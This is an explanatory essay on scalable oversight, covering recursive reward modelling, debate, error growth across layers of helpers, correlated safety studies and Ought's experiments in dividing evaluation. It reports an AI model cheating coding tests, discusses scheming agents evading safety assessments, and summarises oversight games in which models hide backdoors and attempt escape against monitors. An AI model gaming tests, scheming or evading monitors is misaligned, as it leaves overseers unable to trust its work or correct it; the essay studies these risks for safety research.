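Mathematical proof is the extreme case of dividing an evaluation. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the proof in a formal language and a program checks every inference. A proof is about as unstable as an argument can be, since one bad step ruins it, but the program catches even an obfuscated flaw because it checks every step instead of a sample. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and to debate only the fuzzier ones.

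In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike described a hypothetical theorem-proving system as an example of AI whose work people could safely use. Given a formal statement, the system would produce a proof or a counterexample, and a proof checker would reject incorrect proofs. He expected such a system to speed up any alignment research based on formal mathematics and to help find security vulnerabilities in software.

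Even with formal checking, people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose someone formalises the round-trip problem and forgets to require that the trip visit every city. A drive to the next town and back would then count as a solution, and the checker would accept a proof that it is one. Finding the omission requires a reader who knows what the problem was supposed to be. People also have to accept the axioms, and Leike notes that nobody can ever prove them free of contradiction.

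A proof checker also tests only whether the work is correct, which is just one of the kinds of criteria the 2018 paper lists for judging research. Mathematicians still have to decide whether a theorem is new, whether anyone can understand the proof, and whether the result is interesting enough to be worth the effort.

The theory of debate has the same limit. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used Lean, a proof checker, to check their main theorem about variable human judgement, so there is little reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from the conditions. But Lean cannot check whether human judgement of contracts or research papers meets those conditions, because that depends on facts about people.

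## When do verdicts on the parts give the right verdict on the whole?

The debate theorems assume a rule that turns right answers about the parts into the right answer about the whole. Whether anyone can write such a rule depends on the task. The list of parts must include everything that matters, and a helper must be able to judge each part on its own. If several verdicts could be wrong for the same reason, the rule must allow for that. A mistake low in the tree of helpers must also not grow as it passes upwards.

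### An aspect that nobody scores

People given a short list of targets usually attend to other things too, from habit or conscience, but a trained agent may have no comparable reason to. If it can score higher on a listed aspect by doing worse on an unlisted one, training pushes it to do so. Leike and colleagues give the example of a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients, an outcome the agent has to avoid altogether. If a user scores the robot's meals only on taste, cost and speed, leaving out poison does no harm while the robot cooks from ordinary recipes. It becomes dangerous once the robot is good at finding cheap substitutes that taste right, so the list may need to grow as the agent becomes more capable.

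Something similar already happens in programming. Bowkis and colleagues report that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. The score depends only on whether the program passes the tests, and nobody checks whether it does what it was meant to do.

Leike and colleagues propose applying the recursive method to the list itself. One agent suggests how to divide the evaluation, and a second agent points out aspects the suggestion omits. This helps because people often recognise an omission they would not have thought of themselves. Pointing out that the robot's list omits food safety would be enough to fix it.

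Training a critic to point out omissions works less well when the user can't see why an omission matters. The people who assessed the first CFC refrigerants around 1930 cared whether the gases were poisonous or flammable. A critic would have been right to object that nobody had scored their effect on the ozone layer. But chemists only worked out in the 1970s that CFCs damage it, so the assessors would have marked the objection as irrelevant, and training would have taught the critic to stop raising it.

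A critic's failure to find a gap in the list is weak evidence that the list is complete, unless the user knows that the critic would have found a gap if there were one. Leike and colleagues note that the agents in their scheme may share parameters or even be copies of one another. A critic that is a copy of the agent proposing the list will tend to overlook the same things. Ending the list with "is anything else wrong?" makes it complete by definition, but that question is nearly as hard as the original one.

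Leike and colleagues also suggest judging a proposed division by its results in the real world. This can expose omissions nobody had thought of, and it suits work where failures show up quickly and do little harm. With CFCs, exposing the omission this way would have taken more than forty years. For slow or dangerous work, the user has to rely on the critic and on continuing feedback. The user can add a criterion when the agent starts to exploit its absence, but only if they notice the exploitation.

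### Parts that affect one another

*Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) says the economist Herbert Simon pictured a "nearly decomposable" system as a building whose walls limit how much the activity in one room disturbs the next. The idea is associated with Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). *Complex systems* (2011), in a commentary on Simon, explains that a fully decomposable system behaves as the sum of the independent behaviours of its parts. Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems* quotes a later definition of near-decomposability by Simon and a co-author, in which the components do affect each other, but interaction is much denser and faster within a component than between components. Their examples include organs, which consist of tissues, which consist of cells.

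If a piece of work is nearly decomposable, a helper who understands one part well and the rest only roughly will usually judge that part correctly. If it isn't, every helper can judge their own part correctly and the overall verdict can still be wrong. For example, two helpers might check a medical trial. One confirms that the statistical test is valid for unrelated patients. The other confirms that the researchers recruited enough patients and recorded their results accurately. But the researchers recruited whole families, whose members tend to respond alike, so the test overstates the evidence. Both reports are true, but neither helper checked whether the test suited the patients recruited.

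Futility Closet's *The Sussman Anomaly* (2024) retells the best-known case of interacting parts, from Sussman's 1973 doctoral dissertation. Block C sits on top of block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that can move only one block at a time divides this goal into two subgoals, getting A onto B and getting B onto C.

- If the program starts with A, it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It now has to take A off again before it can move B onto C.
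- If the program starts with B, it puts B on C while C is still on A. It has a tower in the wrong order and has to take it apart.

The solution is to interrupt one subgoal to achieve the other, by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. *Blocks World* derives this from a plan of ten operations, in which the program puts A on B, takes it off, and later puts it back. Deleting the four operations that cancel out leaves six, a pick-up and a put-down for each of the three moves.

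The trouble here comes from dividing the work. The finished tower is easy to judge in parts, since one helper can check that A is on B and another that B is on C, and if both are true the tower is right. This favours recursive reward modelling, which leaves the agent free to build the tower in any order. But the helpers have to look at the same finished tower. A helper who approves "A on B" halfway through the clumsy plan approves something the program is about to undo, and a user who gives a reward for each subgoal as soon as the program reaches it reinforces putting A on B too early.

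Agre and Horswill think everyday tasks rarely interact this badly, because people have arranged their surroundings to keep tasks apart. Cooks prepare different recipes on different stretches of the counter. A screwdriver is free again as soon as the screw is in. The contents of a mixing bowl often have to wait, so most households own several bowls instead of scheduling their use. Agre and Horswill consider activities with many interacting components rare, and say people generally do them in settings designed or adapted for the purpose.

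This is encouraging for routine work, though the tasks stay separate largely because of customs and tools that people maintain. An agent that finds its own way of working has no particular reason to follow them. Auditors can check a company's accounts in sections partly because accountants keep the books in a form that allows it. An agent managing the same money by its own method might earn more but leave records that nobody could check in sections.

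Trainers can reduce the problem by also judging each part on how it affects the others. *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (2023) gives the example of a household robot that should learn to cook without making the place so dirty that cleaning becomes hard. Its method trains the skill for each subtask to do well under the worst sequence of subtasks. This requires knowing in advance what the subtasks are and what order they might come in.

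### Sound parts, bad whole

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training scheme that explicitly depends on good parts making a good whole. The scheme divides both the work and the judging.

1. A planner, which may be more capable than any person, splits a hard task into subtasks.
2. A human-level AI system solves each subtask and scores the solution. Developers regularly retrain this system on human feedback, so that it keeps up with changes in people's values.
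3. The planner assembles the partial solutions into a complete one.
4. A verifier checks whether the complete solution is correct.
5. The planner's reward is the verifier's mark plus the sum of the scores for the parts.

Nobody scores whether the complete solution is in line with human values. Mai and colleagues assume that it will be if the partial solutions are, and they call this the part-to-complete generalisation hypothesis. They hope the planner will learn the intention behind the scores for the parts and apply it when assembling the parts.

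Their own example shows how this can fail. An agent booking a group dinner has three subtasks: ask one guest which restaurants they like, find a restaurant that suits everyone, and book a table. A good program asks every guest, finds the overlap and makes one booking. A bad program books a table at every restaurant that each guest names, then looks for the overlap. With six guests who name three restaurants each, it makes 18 bookings. Both programs use the same subtasks, and the human-level system would score them equally well. A verifier that checks only whether the group has a table somewhere everyone likes would also pass both.

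Mai and colleagues argue that their scheme is hard to exploit because an unwanted solution would have to pass many independent checks at once. But the bad booking program passes every check on its parts without any deception, so having many such checks gives little protection against a fault in how the parts are put together.

They suggest three ways to make the hypothesis more likely to hold. The first is to limit how the planner can combine subtasks. A ban on loops inside loops would rule out the bad booking program, but also harmless programs, such as one that compares every guest's diary with every free date. The second is to keep the subtasks about as hard as a person can handle. If they are simpler than that, more of the logic moves into the assembly, which nobody checks, so dividing a task as finely as possible can make it less safe. The third is to have the human-level system judge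 a summary of the complete solution. "Books 18 tables, then chooses one" would reveal the problem, provided the summary included it, but this method again depends on judging the whole solution.

Mai and colleagues say that researchers still have to measure how far the hypothesis holds, and that the answer may vary with the task and the model. They outline a test in which non-experts give feedback on the parts of a risky task in an expert's field, so that an expert standard exists for the complete solution. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The project's page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, lists the 2025 paper and a talk.

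The nearest comparison comes from robotics. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) trained a two-armed robot on 16 simple tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer, and tested it on 13 longer tasks of two to five steps. The robot consistently got further when it was run one subtask at a time than when it was given the full instruction. This suggests that skill at the parts carries over to new combinations to some extent. But the score counted how many milestones the robot reached in order, and a robot could reach all of them in a way nobody wanted, as the booking program did.

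### Verdicts that are wrong together

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan that resembles recursive reward modelling on a larger scale. AI agents and human researchers study whether the next, more capable agent is safe. They combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, which gives the probability that the new agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor.

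They argue that the plan can fail in two places, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Individual studies may contain errors that reviewers miss. Or the studies may all be correct, with their uncertainty honestly stated, and the assessment may still combine them wrongly.

Errors in single studies survive because some of the narrower questions still need judgement. According to Bowkis and colleagues, current oversight schemes assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to every subquestion, even where experts disagree. They also expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot than human ones, and not only because training on human approval favours the mistakes that reviewers overlook:

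- Agents make mistakes that a person would not make and a reviewer would not look for. An agent might name a file in a way that tells the model under test that it is facing a test for scheming.
- Agents may argue in concepts that people can't follow.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

A mistaken assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before any later experiment exposed the mistake.

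Studies that are each correct can still give a wrong overall estimate if they are combined as though they were independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming, and that all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. Treating the papers as independent makes scheming look very unlikely, but the risk is much higher if the theory they share might be false.

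Suppose, for illustration, that a safe system passes every study, and that an unsafe one has a 50% chance of passing each study, independently of the others. Each pass then doubles the odds that the system is safe, so ten passes raise even odds to 1,024 to 1.

If an unsafe system's passes are independent, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten studies, so ten passes give odds of 1,024 to 1 that the system is safe. At the other extreme, all ten studies depend on one assumption, which has a 50% chance of being false. An unsafe system passes every study if the assumption is false and fails every study if it is true. Ten passes then give odds of 2 to 1, the same as one pass. The middle rows of this table assume a small chance of a shared flaw and otherwise treat the passes as independent.

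| Chance of a shared flaw that lets an unsafe system pass everything | Odds of safety after ten passes | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92 to 1 | 1.1% |
| 5% | 20 to 1 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 33% |

In every row, each study on its own doubles the odds. Someone could check all ten studies, find no mistakes, and still be unable to tell from the separate results which row applies. Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw makes the final risk about eleven times as high as it would be if the studies were independent.

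Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of such shared flaws. Agents share weights, training data or a reward model, human reviewers share biases, and studies in one field share methods and concepts. Recursive reward modelling is exposed to all three, particularly if its helpers are copies of one model.

Looking for pairs of similar studies can miss the flaws, because studies can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a third is set to heads only when they differ, each pair of coins is independent even though any two determine the third. The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes wrong at once.

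Bowkis and colleagues think existing schemes do not solve this because they make recombination look easier than it is. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, where the conclusion follows if the parts are true. The parts of a safety assessment, however, are probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. Some later debate protocols attach a probability to each subclaim, but these separate probabilities do not determine how likely the subclaims are to be false together.

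There are several partial remedies. Engineers who write safety cases can draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which, but it includes only the links somebody has thought of. An assessment could rest on a few key papers, but then people have to trust whichever agent picks them. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent produce a few new studies that carry the information in a large body of research. They would score these studies by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could read the new studies, but if the original papers all shared an error, studies scored this way could reproduce it.

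Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than a measurement, and it applies most strongly to questions that no test can settle soon. By contrast, a chip designer who relies on several simulations with the same flaw will discover it when the first chip overheats. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how well agents combine evidence about correlated events with known outcomes, which would at least show how large the errors are where people can check them.

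### Errors that pass from layer to layer

Leike and colleagues thought that if developers could bound how much errors grow from one agent to the next, one could argue that the whole series is aligned with an argument like mathematical induction. The argument would be that the first agent is aligned, and that each aligned agent is good enough to help produce another.

A simple formula shows what the bound has to achieve. Let *e*ₖ be the share of wrong verdicts at layer *k*. Each layer adds some errors of its own, *b*, and turns each error it inherits into *a* errors on average:

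*e*ₖ = *b* + *a* × *e*ₖ₋₁, with *e*₀ = 0.

With *b* at 2%, the result depends heavily on *a*.

| Layer | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 10% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 20% | 51.9% |

When *a* is below 1, the error settles at *b*/(1 − *a*), which is 4% for *a* = 0.5. For this limit to be low, *a* has to be well below 1. At *a* = 0.98 the limit is 100%, though the error takes hundreds of layers to get close to it. If Leike is right that three to five layers are enough for many tasks, the error on those tasks is 15% or less even at *a* = 1.2. That may be tolerable for judging novels, but it is too high for judging whether a system is safe.

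The value of *a* depends largely on how the user combines the parts. If a result passes only when all ten of its parts pass, one mistaken "no" is enough to reject it, and *a* can be close to 10. If three helpers answer the same question and the majority decides, two of them have to be wrong at once for the verdict to be wrong. If each helper is wrong 2% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 2% of the time, the same as a single helper.

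Some evidence comes from teams of AI agents that divide up work. *MASIF* (2026) classified intermediate errors by how the team absorbed them. Setting aside trivial cases, such as lucky coincidences and abandoned actions, the most common were an agent correcting itself (20.3% of all the errors) or finding a way round the problem (14.3%). So some damping happens without anyone designing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between the original fault and its first visible symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and the team then acted on it. In one of the systems, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error that the agents never used. A sample of failures can't show how often errors die out, but this one does show that teams often fail even when they have evidence against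 the error.

Each layer of a decomposition can also lose information. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models a tree of agents in which each one summarises what it receives and passes the summary up. The paper estimates the loss from records of research agents at work. When a search returned a single result, the agent's next message mentioned it only 57.1% of the time. If every summary keeps findings at that rate, a system with two tiers keeps 57% of what a single agent would keep, one with three tiers keeps 33%, and one with four keeps 19%. The figure probably overstates the loss of important findings, since an agent loses nothing by ignoring an irrelevant result. Still, when evaluation relies on summaries, a flaw that a helper notices at the bottom of the tree affects the verdict only if every summary above it includes the flaw.

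He also finds an advantage in having layers. Errors in a temporary helper's working memory disappear when the helper finishes, but errors that reach the top agent persist. With more layers, fewer items reach the top agent, so fewer errors can persist.

### Overseers that oversee their successors

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well a chain of overseers would work. In the chain, a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They measured single links by having language models play four games in which one side tried to evade oversight and the other tried to catch it.

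- **Mafia:** five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy through discussion and votes.
- **Debate:** a judge decides between two debaters without seeing the text they are arguing about.
- **Backdoor Code:** one model hides a malicious function in a program, and another inspects the program.
- **Wargames:** an AI system at an imaginary company tries to escape, and a monitor tries to stop it.

They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points makes a player a ten-to-one favourite. They then worked out how skill at each game rises with a model's general rating, and multiplied the chances of success at each link. Adding links narrows the gap at each one but creates more places to fail. If five links each hold 90% of the time, the whole chain holds only 59% of the time.

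The estimates assume the best number of links for each game and a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. Under those conditions, oversight had an estimated 51.7% chance of succeeding in Debate, but only 13.5% in Mafia, 10% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge who tossed a coin would succeed in half the debates, so the Debate result is close to useless too. More links helped in the games where overseers gained more from extra ability than their opponents did.

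These numbers are rough because Engels and colleagues tested only single links and treated them as independent when they multiplied. In terms of the formula above, multiplying assumes that *a* = 1 − *b*, so no layer repairs an error it inherits. They prompted the models to play the villains, and many of the hidden backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The overseers also had to judge each game as a whole, without a tree of helpers answering narrower questions. The results are a reason to doubt that adding layers is enough by itself, but they don't measure how much dividing the evaluation could improve each link.

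### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive result in the other direction. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, language models working alone usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

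Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each call received a general strategy for the puzzle, the current disk positions and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. They caught errors in two ways.

- **Voting.** The system went on asking for the same move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
- **Red flags.** The system threw away any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because confused answers tended to be long or badly formatted.

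The system completed the puzzle without a wrong move because voting made errors on each move very rare. If each answer is right with probability *p* and has only one rival, an answer that leads by *k* votes is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the system would make about a thousand mistakes over about a million moves without voting. Requiring a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to about one in a billion per move, which gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks would need only a few more votes per move.

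Voting brings *b* in the formula for layers so close to zero that errors don't build up. This works only if the model is right more often than not at every step and doesn't keep making the same mistake when it answers again. The Towers of Hanoi came close to meeting both conditions. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong in both runs. In the full run, however, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

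Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a much shorter puzzle on which the method fails. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two groups of *n* pieces along a row by sliding and jumping them, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. They again supplied the winning strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini, taking one step at a time, could not get beyond *n* = 11, a game of 143 moves. It made almost no errors on most moves, but from *n* = 12 it got a few hard moves wrong more than half the time, and its errors on those moves were consistent.

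Voting makes this worse. According to the formula, if the model is right 40% of the time, an answer with a three-vote lead is right only 23% of the time, and one with a ten-vote lead less than 2% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé did better by making the pieces larger. When the votes disagreed, they had the model plan eight moves ahead from overlapping positions, which often showed that a tempting move led nowhere. With this change, the model solved games up to *n* = 13. Different models also tended to get different moves wrong, so a mixed group of voters might do better than copies of one model.

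Both puzzles are easier to divide and check than most work that people would want to evaluate. The researchers supplied the strategy, so nobody had to find a good way to divide the task, and combining the moves only means putting them in order. Each position has one right move under that strategy, so the system can count votes by checking whether answers match exactly. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) similarly explains the million-step result as a case where agents check one another at every step. Its theory doesn't cover debates between language models, because the messages in them can be persuasive and confidently wrong. Meyerson and colleagues consider it an open question whether every important problem can be divided into steps that a model will probably get right.

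Meyerson and colleagues knew the right move for any position, so before the main run they could measure the model's error rate on a sample, confirm that it was far below 50%, and choose a three-vote lead accordingly. For a question such as whether an experiment on one model bears on the safety of another, there are no known answers to test the helpers against. The user can't tell whether they are right 90% of the time or 40%, and voting would remove nearly all the errors in the first case but make most of the verdicts wrong in the second.

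## What happened when people divided hard thinking among themselves?

In Ought's thought experiment, a person has 15 minutes to answer a question with the help of 100 assistants, who also have 15 minutes each. The question might be about spontaneously broken supersymmetry, which the person has never heard of. If each assistant also had 100 assistants, the two levels would add about 2,500 hours of thinking, more than a year of full-time work. But nobody would have longer than 15 minutes to learn any physics, so the answer would depend on how well they divided the question and passed on what they found.

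Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran experiments to test whether people can do hard thinking by dividing it into small pieces. People did all the pieces because the language models of the time could not. Ought began by dividing the work and then switched to dividing the evaluation, which is closer to recursive reward modelling.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe an experiment that Ought ran from September to November 2018. The tasks came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared page of notes and a shared program, then handed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90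 minutes per puzzle.

The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, so many puzzles got no more time than a single person might have needed. Goldhaber and Evans thought the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for inexperienced players, but they had not compared the two rigorously.

In the longest chain, 41 players spent nearly seven hours in total on one puzzle, so a lack of total time does not explain their failure. An early player had introduced a one-line bug that was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the puzzle and a long program, which nobody could do in ten minutes. After 13 attempts at another puzzle, the answer was wrong by only 0.00000001.

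One player, commenting on Goldhaber and Evans' account, recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. This player made the most progress when someone had set out a self-contained job that required no knowledge of the larger puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes for whoever came next.

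Ought (2018) listed several problems with the experiment. Players usually took several turns to learn to help the next person instead of making as much progress as possible themselves. They could not be sure that strangers had left no bugs in the program. Some could not have solved the puzzles even alone, so Ought found it hard to tell which failures came from dividing the work.

### Ninety seconds per question

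In late 2018, Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions with a web app called Mosaic, which organises questions into a tree. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In most sessions they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. A participant saw one question at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or write subquestions for other people.

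A question that took one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours. The sessions lasted only an hour, so the groups finished few of the questions they tried. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It concluded that dividing the thinking was neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and that the sessions had probably not reached the most difficult part of the problem.

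Ought found that the 90-second limit made people frantic, so it planned to limit how much they could read and write instead, for example to 400 characters. It also added "oracles", participants with full information and unlimited time, who answered any subquestion that the group could obviously have divided further. This left the other participants with the parts where division might fail.

### Judging two experts without reading the text

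By October 2019, Ought had switched from having people divide up the work to having them divide up its evaluation. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* explains the idea with the example of a patient deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert says yes and another says no, and the patient can't tell who is right. But if two experts disagree about which considerations come up in ten particular online posts, the patient can read the posts to find out who is right. Factored evaluation tries to reduce the hard question to questions that the patient can check like this.

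Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. If experts can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce their ability in small pieces. Like Leike, Ought thought judging an answer was often easier than producing one. Dividing any interesting piece of work had also required extremely large trees. Finally, a judgement between two answers provides a score for training a system, while examples of people dividing a task show the system what to do but do not score an attempt that differs from them.

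In the new experiments, a judge answered a question about a music review, such as what the reviewer thought of the album, while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to pass off a false one. The judge could ask up to six questions, and both experts answered each of them. A new judge then decided which of those answers was honest, asking further questions if necessary. Nobody could lie about what the review said or where a quotation came from.

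This is a harsher test than recursive reward modelling requires, because one of the two helpers is always trying to deceive the judge. But as in recursive reward modelling, the helpers have read everything and the judge has not. Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on a single review for more than two months, completing 195 assignments on 42 subquestions, and still had not reached a verdict.

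Ought had expected people to find good strategies by playing repeatedly, but most of the strategies they found were specific to the game's rules or to the music reviews. Ought's own staff also found it hard to devise good strategies. One idea was for the judge to ask the experts what procedure to use to choose between them, and then follow it. Another was for each expert to give a complete argument at the start. Ought thought none of the ideas was enough on its own.

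To keep the trees small, Ought introduced a version of the game in which the experts agreed to explore only one branch and conceded the rest. The honest expert then has to know which branch contains the error, as in the debate about counting primes.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's most carefully measured experiment tested whether people could judge an argument if each of them saw only one step. Ought (2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert. For each review, an expert who had read all of it wrote a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert chose quotations that might undermine each step.

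Judges who had not read the review assessed the steps separately. Some used the quotations for a subclaim to estimate how likely it was to be true. Others estimated how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true. The quotations for each step were limited to 200 characters, with another 200 for the rebuttal, while a whole review could run to 5,000. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

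Ought analysed 2,722 judgements on 49 of these arguments and compared the results with those from simpler versions, in which judges saw either the claim alone or the claim with quotations but no subclaims.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
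| Subclaims with quotations, judged step by step | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Evidence helped, since judges who saw only the claim were guessing. The step-by-step version, which used subclaims, let through only one false claim, the kind of error Ought most wanted to avoid. But it rejected more than half of the true claims and reached only one more correct verdict than the version without subclaims. Ought said it could not tell from its results whether the two versions differed.

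Even 69% is inflated, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, separately for each version. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their answers. For the step-by-step version, three ways of combining them gave between 55% and 67% correct verdicts, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

The rule that every step must pass explains much of the judges' caution. The arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If the steps were independent, judges who passed a sound step 81% of the time would accept about 42% of the true claims, as they did. At the same rate, they would accept fewer than 2% of true claims whose arguments had 20 steps. To accept even half of those, they would have to pass each sound step nearly 97% of the time.

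Ought then reviewed the judges' mistakes. At the pass mark it used for this review, they had wrongly accepted nine claims and wrongly rejected 12. In eight of the nine, the judges had not noticed that essential evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. In fact the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could object only by quoting the review, and so could not point out that the argument had skipped a step.

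Other errors came from quotations that meant something different in context. A false claim that a film was about high-school activists relied on the reviewer's words "kids" and "brats", which referred to immature people in their twenties. The full review made this clear, partly by mentioning that one character was a college graduate, but the clues were too scattered to fit into a short quotation.

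The same difficulty affected true claims. One reviewer showed approval of a film through a long description of the indignities its heroine suffers, without stating in any single sentence that the film was good. Ought thought the evidence for half of the wrongly rejected claims was too ambiguous or indirect for a small argument. It hoped larger trees would solve this, but did not test whether they would.

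### What paid crowds could divide

Crowdsourcing researchers had tried to divide complex work among strangers some years earlier. In 2011, Aniket Kittur and colleagues described CrowdForge, a system for organising workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. To produce an encyclopaedia article, workers first wrote an outline, then others each collected a fact for one section, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. Readers rated the articles at least as highly as ones that workers had written alone.

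The task was easy to divide because the sections of a short reference article hardly depend on one another. Someone collecting facts about a city's transport does not need to know what is in the history section. Kittur and colleagues' success therefore shows that strangers can divide complex writing when an outline can keep the parts separate. It is weaker evidence that they can divide work where a discovery in one part changes what the others should contain, as often happens in crowd-written fiction.

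*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine, 2017) studied 22 workers in six online teams that were building websites according to a workflow, a plan that divides the job into tasks in advance. The workflows helped the workers coordinate, but often stopped them from changing course when they learned something new about the job. The researchers argued that sufficiently complex goals always require such changes, so fixed workflows may remain unable to handle complex work, however well designed they are.

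This objection is weaker against dividing the evaluation, because the result is already finished when people judge it. But what they need to check may still change. An auditor who finds an unexplained payment has to ask questions that were not on the original list. The judges in Ought's music-review experiments wrote new questions after reading earlier answers, but the judges of the film arguments could not, because an expert had fixed every step beforehand.

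### Four explanations for the failures

People may have failed in these experiments because they lacked context, because writing good subquestions and notes took too long, because they were bad at dividing problems, or because the tasks cannot be divided into parts. Each explanation implies a different remedy.

| Explanation | Remedy | Best evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | Let each person see more | Some misleading film quotations would have been clear at 300 characters instead of 200 |
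| Cost of writing subquestions and notes | Allow more people or more hours | SAT questions took the group at least six times as long as one person |
| Poor skill at dividing | Train people, or have experts write the divisions | Mistakes by the experts who wrote the film arguments contributed to eight of the 12 wrongly rejected claims |
| A task that does not divide | Give the whole task to one person | None that rules out the other three |

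The relay results don't show which of these explanations is right. The players who inherited ten pages of notes lacked context, but the notes were long partly because earlier players had written them badly. A player who was weak at mathematics might have failed even with perfect notes. Goldhaber said afterwards that it was unclear whether the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software was to blame, and that the experiment settled little about the larger question. Having the same players solve the same puzzles alone would at least have shown how much the handovers reduced their success.

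The film experiment comes closer. Someone who had read the review knew the answer, so the questions were not too hard for one person. The judges did not write the divisions, so their skill at dividing cannot explain the errors. The remaining possible causes are the limits on context, the quality of the experts' arguments, and the difficulty of each step, and Ought traced individual errors to all three. But it made these diagnoses afterwards and did not rerun the experiment with longer quotations or better arguments to see whether the errors went away.

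None of the experiments could show that a task cannot be divided, because when a group fails, there may always be a better division that nobody has thought of. Researchers could make the existence of such a division unlikely by having skilled people try many divisions with plenty of time and context, but no experiment described here came close to doing this.

### How much can small experiments show?

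Supporters of dividing the work can reply that these results are weak evidence about its limits. Ought called the 2018 experiments exploratory and did not offer them as substantial evidence either way. Most relay players had only a few turns, which is too little practice to show how well people can do the task. The budgets were also tiny. A tree of 10,000 assistants is impractical with people, but Ought planned to train AI systems to imitate the small steps, and those systems could repeat them at far lower cost. Recursive reward modelling can also let each helper read the whole result, so it would avoid many of the errors that came from short quotations.

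This is a fair reply to the relay experiment, but a weaker one to the others. The Mosaic participants came from AI research organisations, and Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, described the early participants as people who knew the research background. In the film experiment, Ought's own employees wrote the claims and the arguments. They had instructions to choose claims that suited two-level trees, and the source was a one-page review. This task was much easier than judging a research paper or a business plan, and the judges were still wrong about three times in ten.

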